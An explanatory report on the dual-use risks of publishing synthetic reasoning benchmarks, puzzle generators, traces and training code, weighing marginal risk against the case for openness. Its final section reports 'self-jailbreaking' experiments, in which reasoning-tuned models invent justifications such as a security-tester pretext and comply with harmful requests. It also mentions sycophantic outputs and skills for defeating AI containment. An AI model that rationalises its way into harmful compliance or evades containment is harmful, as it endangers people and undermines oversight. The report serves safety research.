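# Dual-Use Risks of Releasing Synthetic Reasoning Benchmarks and Training Code for Language Models

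## What researchers release and how it can be used for training

A language model is a program that generates text, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers use benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with a method for scoring the answers, to measure how well these models reason. Many benchmarks are now synthetic, meaning that a program or another model generates the problems rather than people collecting them from exams or websites. Groups that publish papers on reasoning often also release the problems, the worked solutions they trained on, and the training code. Other groups rely on this material to check the results and improve on them.

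Released benchmarks and training code may be dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Anyone who can repeat a training run can also change it, and some of the files may be as useful to a person who wants a model's help with a cyberattack or a pathogen as they are to a graduate student. The risk depends heavily on what the files contain. Logic puzzles about an imaginary island contain nothing harmful, and a training script is a method that isn't tied to any subject, but a benchmark in virology or hacking itself contains hazardous material. People debating openness often treat these three kinds of material alike, although evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

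### What a release may contain

A research artifact is anything that accompanies a paper and that others can run or train on. Work on reasoning commonly produces the following.

| Artifact | What it lets a stranger do | What the stranger still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test items with answers | Score a model, or train one on the questions | A model; for training, also code and computing power |
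| Generator and verifier (a program that makes new problems and one that checks answers) | Make fresh problems without limit and mark attempts automatically | A base model, training code, and computing power for many attempts at each problem |
| Reasoning traces (the written steps a model produced on the way to an answer) | Train another model to imitate the steps | A base model, a standard script and a few hours on good hardware |
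| Training scripts | Repeat a run, or apply the same procedure to other data | Data, a base model, hardware, and enough skill to adapt the settings |
| Training environment (a simulated setting with tasks and a grader) | Let a model act, for instance by running commands, and score what it does | A model that sometimes succeeds, training code, and machines to host the simulation |
| Model weights | Run the model privately and modify it | Hardware; for modification, also data and code |

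An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, can be downloaded and modified by anyone. Weights are the most immediately usable artifact because they provide all of the model's capabilities on the day of the download. They also make the other artifacts useful to outsiders, who need a base model to train on the traces and puzzles, and very few people can afford to make one themselves. A paid service can sometimes substitute for open weights, since some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights.

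Releases differ in how complete they are. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and of several smaller models trained on its outputs. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) pointed out a month later in *Logic-RL* that DeepSeek had not released the training code or data. They wrote their own code, borrowed the reward design from DeepSeek's description, and used logic puzzles as data. A clear description of a method can evidently replace the training code, at least for a capable team.

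A training script mostly saves its users work. The *Logic-RL* team found that its early scoring rules let the model collect reward by skipping the reasoning, guessing repeatedly, or writing filler in place of reasoning, and had to revise them several times. Someone who downloads the finished code gets those corrections without repeating that work.

### One puzzle and its checker

*Logic-RL* uses an old type of logic puzzle called knights and knaves. An island has two kinds of inhabitants: knights, who make only true statements, and knaves, who make only false ones. For example, A might say "B is a knave" and B might say "we are both knights".

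If A is a knight, A's statement is true, so B is a knave. B's claim that both are knights is then false, which is consistent with B being a knave. If A is a knave, A's statement is false, so B is a knight and B's claim must be true. But that claim makes A a knight, which is a contradiction. Therefore, A is a knight and B is a knave.

A program can do this without any insight. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, state the rule it needs: a person is a knight if and only if that person's statement is true. Let A stand for "A is a knight" and B for "B is a knight". The puzzle becomes

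(A ⇔ not B) and (B ⇔ (A and B)).

There are four ways to assign true and false to the two letters, and only making A true and B false satisfies both halves. With eight islanders there are 2⁸ = 256 assignments, which a computer can check in an instant. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses the same translation to pass the puzzles to a general-purpose logic solver.

To generate a puzzle, the program picks a number of islanders, gives each a random statement built from "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if", solves the result, and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one assignment works. It then fills in names and turns the logic into English. For eight people and moderately nested statements, the *Memorization* study estimates that there are about 10²⁴ distinct puzzles and that about 30% of them have a single solution, so the program needs three or four tries for each usable puzzle.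 The dataset behind *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) has 80,000 puzzles for training and 10,000 for testing, and anyone can make more by running the program for longer.

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as having four parts: a sampler that draws an input, a function that computes the correct output, a template that words the problem, and a verifier that compares a model's answer with the correct one and returns 1 or 0. For the island, these parts are the random statements, the solver, the English sentences and the final comparison.

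### How a checker becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses that verifier to train a model without human grading or worked solutions. The model attempts each puzzle several times, and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The training code then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely, and the process repeats.

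A widely used version is group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek later used for R1. Its central quantity is the advantage of an attempt, which measures how much better the attempt did than the others at the same puzzle:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

For four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the differences from it are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Each difference squares to 0.25, so the variance is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. The calculation here divides the sum of squares by four, while dividing by three would give advantages of about ±0.87. The code then raises the probability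 of every token, or piece of text, in the first and last attempts and lowers it in the middle two. A clipping rule limits how far any probability can move in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

If only one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage under this formula rises to about +1.73 while each failure gets −0.58, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This matters for misuse because the method can strengthen an ability that a model shows only occasionally, but it cannot teach a task that the model never solves. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, before a task was worth training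 on. Xiang and colleagues left one type of problem out of their experiments on a small model because the model almost never earned a reward on it.

The formula also receives only a number from the puzzle's checker and contains nothing about knights or knaves, so any other checker that returns a number could replace the puzzle's.

Real systems use somewhat more elaborate rewards than 1 and 0. *Logic-RL* gave +2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2 for an unreadable one, and added or subtracted a point for format. It also used a related algorithm that worked better in its tests. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles raised its average accuracy on the puzzles from 19% to 89%. Its scores on two American mathematics contests, which were not part of the training, rose by 125% and 38% relative to the starting model. These gains are striking for such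 a small set of toy puzzles, although a relative gain of 125% is easier to reach from a low starting score.

The method takes a lot of computing power. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reward alone, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Smaller projects use much less. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models of four to seven billion parameters on visual puzzles using one machine with four high-end graphics processors (H100s).

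### Training on traces

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler because the model doesn't attempt the questions itself and no verifier checks its answers. The training code gives the model a question and a finished reasoning trace, then adjusts the parameters to make each token of the trace more probable given the question and the preceding tokens. Training on traces from a stronger model is called distillation.

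The best-known demonstration is *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which collected 59,029 questions, had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace for each, and filtered the pool down to 1,000. Fine-tuning an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on those 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on sixteen H100s. The model's score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 2024 rose from 8 to 15, and to 17 when it was made to think longer. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the price of the run at a few tens of dollars. That excludes the 59,000 calls to Gemini, the failed experiments and the very large cost of the base model. Someone repeating the run doesn't have to pay for those, however, because the s1 team released its weights, data and code, and another developer had already released the base model.

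Only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reached the right answer by the team's grading, but the model still improved. Imitation seems to teach a model how to work through problems more than it teaches correct answers. The *Memorization* study similarly found that fine-tuning on detailed steps helped models solve new island puzzles even when the steps contained errors. Its generator can also write out reasoning steps, so a puzzle program can supply traces without a teacher model. *Warm Up Before You Train* (2025) chose knights and knaves puzzles for its teacher's traces because they need no specialist knowledge, which leaves reasoning habits for the model to learn.

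Training on traces takes little compute, but the developer needs a good source of them. Training with a verifier doesn't require that source, but it takes many more attempts and a base model that can already succeed occasionally. Barber and Denain heard that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer traces because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. An amateur with bad intentions would probably prefer them for the same reason.

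### Reasoning Gym

The knights-and-knaves generator makes one type of problem. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) puts more than 100 generators and their verifiers in one public library covering algebra, arithmetic, geometry, graphs, logic, games and several other areas. It has three design principles. A program must be able to check the answers to every task without human judgment. Tasks should have large solution spaces, so that a model gains more from a general strategy than from memorizing or exploiting the scoring. Every task's difficulty must be adjustable, for example by changing the number of nodes in a graph or the degree of a polynomial. Other settings change a problem's structure, or only its wording.

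The team used the library both to test models and to train them. The tests clearly separated the models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% on the hard settings, while the best model without special reasoning training scored 41.5%. Training improved two small open-weight models, though unevenly. After training on the library's mathematical tasks, Qwen2.5-3B went from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, an established benchmark that the library does not contain, while Llama-3.2-3B gained about one point. On the easier GSM8K, both gained half a point, which is within the margin of error. Any estimate of what a release enables therefore has to specify the base model, since the same files can help one model substantially and another hardly at all. Whether such gains extend to hazardous fields would have to be tested separately.

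The release includes the generators, the training infrastructure and the experimental configurations. The base model and the hardware are the only artifacts in the table above that a user has to supply.

*Reasoning Core* (Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo, 2025) presents a similar library for formal logic, planning and equations. Its verifiers are external theorem provers and planning software, which can automatically check answers too complex for a simple comparison.

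### Environments that models write

A person had to program each of those generators. In 2026 several groups had language models do it instead. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a keyword and has it invent a reasoning task and write three functions for it. One draws random instances at a chosen difficulty, one words the question, and one scores an answer as 1 or 0. In one example, the model wrote a task about finding the corner-to-corner path through a grid of numbers with the smallest sum, and used a standard algorithm to compute the correct sum. A second round of model calls reviews the code and sends faulty tasks back for revision. Finally, a model tries the problems, and the pipeline drops any task that doesn't get harder as the difficulty setting increases.

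The team started with about 100 keywords and eight tasks for each, kept 418 environments, and drew 16,000 training problems from them. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on these problems improved from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a general reasoning benchmark. This is not a fully independent test, because the team based some of the keywords on that benchmark's task types, but the model also improved on two mathematics benchmarks that the team did not use to choose keywords.

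Newer systems build environments for agents, which are models that act through software tools. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite existing command-line tasks into harder, easier or different versions, each with instructions, data, a reference solution, tests and a sealed software container. They keep a task only if the reference solution passes the tests. Training on 100 such tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on a set of terminal tasks from 40.0% to 49.2%, and the code is public. *EnvSched* (2026) lists other automatically built collections, the largest with 1,000 environments. Xiang and colleagues turned 300 existing environments into tens of thousands by chaining them, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

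Models still write unreliable verifiers when they have to work from the task alone. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks. The best scored 62.1 on an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to accepting valid answers and rejecting invalid ones, and the most common error was rejecting correct solutions. These errors slow an automated pipeline more than they stop it, because it can discard bad tasks and keep the rest, as ReSyn and Envs-FORGE both do. The errors also mean that a carefully tested, human-made verifier is still useful to anyone who downloads it.

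### Why benchmarks and training sets have merged

Researchers used to treat a benchmark as a fixed list of questions that loses its value once models have trained on it. Even then, keeping benchmarks out of training data was partly a matter of convention. The question pool for s1 included old contest papers and problems from several published benchmarks, and the team removed only those that overlapped with its own tests. *TRON* notes that newer models absorb popular reasoning datasets during training anyway.

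A puzzle generator removes the need to keep a fixed test set out of training. Its owner can train a model on a million puzzles and test it on a thousand new ones, using the same function to compute the reward and score the test. Barber and Denain describe the same environments being used for reinforcement learning, benchmarking and producing traces. An employee of one company that builds such environments estimated 10 to 20 times as many requests for training as for testing. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that environments designed for evaluation also work for training, and Envs-FORGE stores its training tasks in the file format of Terminal-Bench, an established test. Conversely, Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, present a system for making training environments and evaluate it largely as one would a benchmark, by how hard the tasks are and how well they separate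 strong models from weak ones.

Evaluation data remains partly distinct from training data when developers keep a held-out set of test items, which they never publish so that nobody can train on them. Labeling published items "for evaluation only" expresses an intention but doesn't prevent anyone from training on them. A reviewer assessing how a release could be used therefore has to treat a public benchmark with an automatic verifier as training material.

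### Three routes to harm

A release could contribute to harm by three routes, and each needs its own evidence.

One risk is that a model stops refusing harmful requests. Developers train their models to decline such requests, and further training, even on innocuous material, might weaken this behavior. The model would gain no new knowledge but would comply with harmful requests more often. The natural measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives an answer judged harmful, compared before and after the training. Traces, puzzles and scripts could all be used in such training if the user has an open-weight model or access to a fine-tuning service.

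Another is a gain in dangerous capability, such as when the model becomes better at finding flaws in software or planning laboratory work. This could happen directly, when someone trains a model in an environment built for hacking, or indirectly, if skill at puzzles carries over. The direct case is much easier to argue because the training rewards the dangerous skill itself. In both cases, one needs to know the uplift and the marginal risk as well as the gain in test scores. Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with the model's help, and marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing resources already make possible.

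The last kind of harm is disclosure of hazardous facts. A reader may learn something dangerous from a virology question and its correct answer, without a model, hardware or a training run. Reasoning traces in such a field may reveal more than the answers do, since they include the intermediate steps. A knights-and-knaves generator cannot cause this kind of harm, because its puzzles contain no facts about the world.

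## Theoretical arguments for and against open release

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His examples include specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas that are dangerous even without the details. Drawing attention to a fact that is already public can also be a hazard.

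Specific data, such as the answer key to a virology test, could be hazardous, and so might a general idea, such as a description of a new training method.

### The argument for caution

It takes several more steps to get from hazardous facts to withholding datasets and code. One is that other people can use what researchers publish. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, list four by-products of testing models for dangerous capabilities that could help spread those capabilities:

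- Results can show that a new kind of attack is possible, and so encourage others to invest in it. The paper recalls a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be built.
- Evaluation datasets are dual-use because other people could fine-tune their own models on them.
- Elicitation techniques, meaning the prompts and fine-tuning methods that bring out a model's hidden abilities, could work on similar models in the wrong hands. The paper advises particular care with techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find.
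- Models that researchers deliberately train to be dangerous are a risk in themselves. Where that training is new enough to count as research in its own right, the paper compares it to "gain-of-function" work in virology.

Open release is also irreversible. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month. A dataset likewise cannot be withdrawn once others have copied it.

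Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each take an action alone, so the most optimistic one determines whether it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups could each release the same harmful artifact, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one group releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real groups read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the chance would lie between 10% and 65%. The three philosophers recommend that each group give weight to the fact that others have held back.

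That remedy could also block harmless releases. If every group had to agree before anyone published, the most cautious group would decide. Ten groups that each had an independent 10% chance of judging a harmless artifact dangerous would block it 65% of the time.

Together, these steps favor withholding anything that might be dangerous, because a mistaken release is permanent and more likely than any one group would expect. The argument is good for a virology answer key but poor for puzzles, where it relies mostly on the assumption that they might be dangerous. Anyone can fine-tune a model on any dataset, so a reviewer cannot use that possibility alone to decide which datasets to withhold. Shevlane and colleagues make their claim only about tests of dangerous capabilities.

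They also suggest keeping some safety tests private, for a reason that has little to do with misuse. If the tests circulate online, developers may train on them, by accident or to pass an audit, and the scores then no longer indicate how safe a model is.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A publication can help defenders as well as attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes what determines which side gains more.

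How much a release helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or heard of it from other attackers, whether they can understand and apply it, and how much else they need. Those who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it. This zone differs by artifact. A new insight helps groups nearly as skilled as the researchers. Code helps less skilled groups, because skilled ones can rebuild it from the accompanying paper, and weights help anyone who cannot pay for training.

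Publication does defenders little good unless a solution exists, people start working on it, and defenders can deploy it cheaply.

Software flaws are good candidates for disclosure by these tests. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so it makes sense to publish it after giving the vendor time to fix it. The case for disclosure is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to give up master keys, lock by lock. The case for publishing a centrifuge blueprint is weaker still, because it helps a country enrich uranium but doesn't help others protect themselves against nuclear attack.

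Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to AI researchers who applied conclusions from computer security to AI without checking that they fit. They argue that many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people will not stop recognizing each other by voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

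The usual security argument for disclosure fails for a puzzle generator, because publishing it reveals no flaw for defenders to patch. It also reveals no flaw for attackers to exploit. Most of the framework's other questions are easy to answer. An attacker who can run reinforcement learning can certainly write a knights-and-knaves solver, whose central rule fits on one line, so few people could use the generator but not write one themselves. If training on puzzles did make a model more useful to criminals, the defenses would be the existing ones against hacking or fraud, and publishing the generator would not affect those defenses.

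The comparison with software works better for other releases. If a team discovers that fine-tuning on harmless traces makes a model stop refusing harmful requests, publishing this flaw in the model's safety training lets companies that sell fine-tuning services test for it and respond. They cannot fix the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Hacking environments also fit the framework well, because defenders can train on them too and can patch much of what the resulting models find. A set of virology questions is closer to the centrifuge, since a vaccine may take years or never arrive.

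### Marginal risk

Neither argument so far establishes how much a given release adds to risk. The idea of marginal risk entered the debate over open models through a policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief called for judging the risk of open models relative to closed models or existing technologies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) builds on this by defining marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or existing technologies such as web search already allow. By this definition, an open model that only repeats what is on Wikipedia adds no marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming.

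Their framework has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, and describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models. The analyst then presents evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The team assessed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The team added that this did not make the six wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk.

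The team reached different conclusions about its own two examples. It judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, where attackers and defenders both already had good tools. It judged the risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open models made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and harm had already occurred. The team made the first judgment in February 2024, when models were far weaker at hacking, and assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. That judgment needs a new analysis before it is applied to current models.

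An example with invented numbers shows how the idea applies to research artifacts. Suppose a harmful project takes 100 hours with everything already available. Artifact A would save 5 of those hours, and artifact B would save 60. By this measure, B adds twelve times as much as A, even if the two files look equally technical.

How much a release helps a malicious user depends on what is already available and which hours of work it saves. Suppose a harmful project takes 100 hours, and artifact A would save 5 of them while artifact B would save 60. Someone who would give up after 50 hours fails with A and succeeds with B. But if a free tool already saves 55 of the same 60 hours, releasing B only shortens the project from 45 hours to 40. And B makes no difference if it only shortens the reading and the remaining 40 hours require laboratory skills that the person lacks. Kapoor and colleagues make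 a similar point about biological attacks, where access to information may not be the main obstacle.

The case against releasing puzzle generators is weak at the first of the six steps, because it is hard to name an attacker who needs one and could not get it elsewhere. Reasoning Gym already covers so many kinds of puzzle that one more generator would add very little. A hacking environment with tested graders could add more, because it is laborious to build. In its worst-case fine-tuning study, OpenAI tried to measure how much releasing open weights would add to what attackers can already do.

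Kapoor and colleagues do not present the framework as a rule for deciding what to release. It has no method for weighing risks against benefits or measuring what is lost by not releasing, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Small increments

People who judge each release only by its marginal risk can miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose ten artifacts come out in succession, and each raises the risk of some harm by 3% over its previous level. Every publisher can truthfully call the increase small, but together the releases raise the risk by about 34% (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem and warns that it could lead people to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing.

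This happens because the baseline moves with every release. An analyst who compared the risk after the tenth artifact with the risk before the first would see the whole 34%. This is a relative figure, so its importance depends heavily on whether the initial risk was one in a million or one in ten.

One reply is that increments often overlap. Someone who has one logic puzzle generator gains almost nothing from nine similar ones. The compounding calculation assumes that each artifact adds something new, which is more plausible for a better base model, a set of traces, a working training script and a hacking environment, because each makes the others more useful.

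Another reply is that defenses improve too. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a more resilient society and better defensive tools could keep marginal risk low even as models advance. If each release raises the risk by 3% and defenders then cut it by 3%, each round multiplies it by 1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991, and after ten rounds it is about 1% lower than at the start. This only works if the defenses address the same harm and arrive in time, and the master-key example shows that they may not.

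People also argue that restraint is pointless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this as a reason to advance AI capabilities and calls for much stronger evidence before anyone does so. Shevlane and Dafoe go further. They argue that researchers should disregard both the likelihood that others will publish and the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature, and should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

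Assessing the combined effect of many releases conflicts with the marginal approach, which considers only what each release adds to what already exists. Each approach seems right for a different decision. Marginal risk is the relevant quantity for a single team choosing whether to upload a file, because the team can only affect what that file adds. The combined effect matters more for a conference or a large laboratory, which sets a policy for hundreds of files.

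A comparison made at release can also go out of date. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model remains easy to manipulate. It recommends setting triggers for a new evaluation. Datasets have the same problem because their effect depends on the model trained on them. A dataset that barely helped the base models of 2025 may help a later one more, and its publisher can no longer withdraw it.

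### The case for openness

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework leaves out every benefit of publication other than security, as they point out. They accept that the general benefits of sharing a technology may outweigh the harm even when attackers gain more than defenders.

The most basic benefit of open release is that other people can check the work. A reported score means little if the model saw the test questions during training, and Kapoor and colleagues note that outsiders need information about the training data to find out whether it did. Companies also tend to retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments that used them. The *Logic-RL* team had to correct mistakes in its reward design, which suggests that much can depend on details a short description of a method might omit.

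Outside scrutiny is especially valuable for safety. Casper and colleagues, who also warn about the dangers of open weights, credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a near-frontier model. They argue that a rigorous science of managing these risks requires openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that wider scrutiny of earlier technologies exposed problems the developers had missed, often because the people checking belonged to the groups being harmed. Shevlane and Dafoe also value being able to see what laboratories are working on, because it is difficult to hold laboratories accountable otherwise.

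Defenders also use released artifacts. Kapoor and colleagues cite tools that detect machine-written disinformation, and work in which language models helped a testing program check more code for flaws. Some studies need models without safety filters, for example to simulate toxic speech online. Testing whether harmless traces weaken refusals requires traces, a training script and a model, all of which a cautious policy might withhold.

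Openness also determines who can take part in research. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million at early 2024 prices, far more than most university departments can afford. Withholding a puzzle generator would hardly inconvenience a large company, whose engineers could write another, but it might end a student's project. A release most helps people in the Goldilocks zone, who can use it but couldn't have made it. They include students and small laboratories as well as moderately skilled criminals. The students and laboratories surely far outnumber the criminals, but one criminal can do a lot of damage if the artifact is dangerous enough.

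Kapoor and colleagues wrote mainly about weights, but they stress that several kinds of research also need the training data and other materials. The scientific case for releasing data and code is therefore at least as good as the case for releasing weights. The risk is also much lower for puzzles. Releasing hazardous benchmarks has real benefits, but not all of them require public release, since a modest number of vetted researchers could do much of the checking.

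### Whether better reasoning favors safety

Even if no single puzzle set matters, many releases together may make models better at reasoning in general. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether that is good. Some favor speeding up helpful capabilities ahead of dangerous ones, an approach described in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. Others doubt that anyone can separate the two.

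In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue for selectively improving models' conceptual reasoning, which they describe as the skill needed for questions that no experiment or proof can settle. The team, from the nonprofit Redwood Research and the AI developer Anthropic, reasons that AI systems may eventually do most of the work of reducing AI risk, so much depends on whether they become good at it before they acquire high-risk capabilities. Many questions about governing and aligning AI require conceptual reasoning, but models lag at it because current training relies on reliable feedback. The team built three benchmarks to measure the skill. The largest component compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments on philosophy, decision theory and AI risk with those of experts. The best model scored 73.6 on the combined index in August 2026,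 against an estimated ceiling of about 91.

An opposing post, *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), argues that both safety research and AI development suffer when models handle messy concepts badly or become unreliable where there is no correct answer to check, so fixing these weaknesses would speed up both. As precedents, it cites training on logic problems, which has improved models on unrelated mathematics tests, and the prompt "let's think step by step", which seemed a harmless way to draw out better answers but helped lead to reasoning models. Faster progress would leave less time for work that cannot be hurried, such as campaigning for a pause or developing ways to verify how computing power is used. The critic also doubts that skill is the main obstacle to handing safety research over to AI systems, since people would first have to trust them.

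A proponent who had worked on a decision theory dataset replied in the comments, conceding that some of the benefit will spill over but arguing that the amount is small. AI companies already spend enormous sums on general capabilities, so an outside dataset can add little there, while philosophy is neglected and easier to improve. The proponent recalls that older Claude models sometimes wrote nonsense such as "because 0>1" when working on decision theory, though not in other mathematical contexts. If skill in mathematics can fail to carry over to philosophy, perhaps improvements in philosophy will not carry over to AI development. The critic had anticipated part of this argument and objected that it is hard to believe at once that the work is tractable, that it overlaps with general capabilities, and that companies have already found every easy gain in those capabilities. The proponent has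 no difficulty believing all three, arguing that someone could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, a language with few living speakers, without being able to make them much better at it in English, even though the two tasks overlap heavily.

The proponent also raises a danger the critic had not addressed. Some skills, such as finding weaknesses in the schemes people use to contain an AI system, would help the system seize control but are of little commercial interest. Companies are not training for these skills directly, so an outside dataset could make a noticeable difference.

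Neither side has measured the spillover it argues about, and the evidence from puzzles partly supports both. Training models on knights-and-knaves puzzles also improved their results in mathematics contests, as the critic would expect, but the gains from Reasoning Gym varied too much between base models to show a dependable general effect. Both results concern mathematics, not AI research or philosophy.

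The proponents' case doesn't extend easily to puzzle generators. They want to improve reasoning on problems whose answers no program can check, but puzzle generators are useful because they produce problems a program can check. According to the proponents, companies already train heavily on checkable problems, so another set of puzzles should do little to improve safety or speed up AI development.

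A short post, *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities whose advancements selectively favor safe over unsafe superintelligence* (2026), proposes experiments to test whether better reasoning favors safety. Its author wants better reasoning but has not seen an adequate explanation of why it would. The experiments would measure desirable qualities alongside undesirable ones, for instance by checking whether a model that becomes more consistent in its probability estimates also becomes more inclined to deceive or better at it. Researchers could test puzzles the same way, by training a model on them and measuring both qualities before and after.

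## Experiments on whether harmless reasoning data weakens a model's refusals

Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally make a model refuse less. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They took models trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned them on standard instruction data, which pairs everyday requests with helpful answers. Afterward, the models complied with more harmful requests. Deliberately harmful training data weakens refusals more, but a company that sells fine-tuning can screen for it. Harmless examples pass such filters, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out. The same paper summarizes explanations researchers have since proposed, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply and that it depends on a small share of the model's parameters.

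Later experiments used reasoning models, which write out their steps, so researchers could read how a model went from recognizing a harmful request to answering it. These experiments also varied the starting model, the data and the training method, and the resulting loss of refusals ranged from severe to none.

### Attack success before and after reasoning training

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, reported some of the largest drops in refusals. They compared nine open-weight reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, to the non-reasoning models they were trained from. Three were versions of s1.1, the successor to s1, in different sizes, two were models DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the rest came from Microsoft, Nvidia and other developers. The reasoning training covered mathematics, science, code and puzzles, and had nothing to do with harmful requests.

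Each model received the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plainly harmful requests on subjects such as hate speech and illegal goods, and could reason for at most 500 tokens. GPT-5 rated only the final answers, from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert and detailed instructions), and any score of 2 or more counted as a successful attack. Attack success was below 5% for the starting models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models. The seven-billion-parameter s1.1 reached 80.2% after training on only 1,000 reasoning traces.

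The threshold for success is low. A mostly unhelpful answer earns a 2 if it contains one non-trivial detail, so the attack success rate overstates how much real help the models gave. But many answers were more helpful to an attacker than that. The authors examined 102 cases in which s1.1-7B had reasoned its way to compliance, and about 90% of the answers scored 3, meaning an accurate outline with some specifics. The token cap makes the figures harder to apply to normal use, since reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. A longer trace might lead a model to refuse after all, or to produce a justification for complying.

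The models could apparently still recognize harm. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same prompts as safe or unsafe, the models got 95–99% right. But every prompt was unsafe, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two fine-tuned models. The classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests with 98% accuracy, but could no longer predict whether the model would refuse.

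### How a model reasons its way to compliance

Yong and Bach call the failure self-jailbreaking because the model itself supplies the kind of trick, or "jailbreak", that people use to get around a model's refusals. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote in its reasoning that the request was a problem, then that it might come from a security professional testing the shop's defenses, and answered. Other reasoning traces treated a question as hypothetical or as part of a story. The prompts contained no such context. Yong and Bach also searched s1.1's training data for common phrases used in these justifications, such as "maybe the user", and found none, so the model can't simply have copied them.

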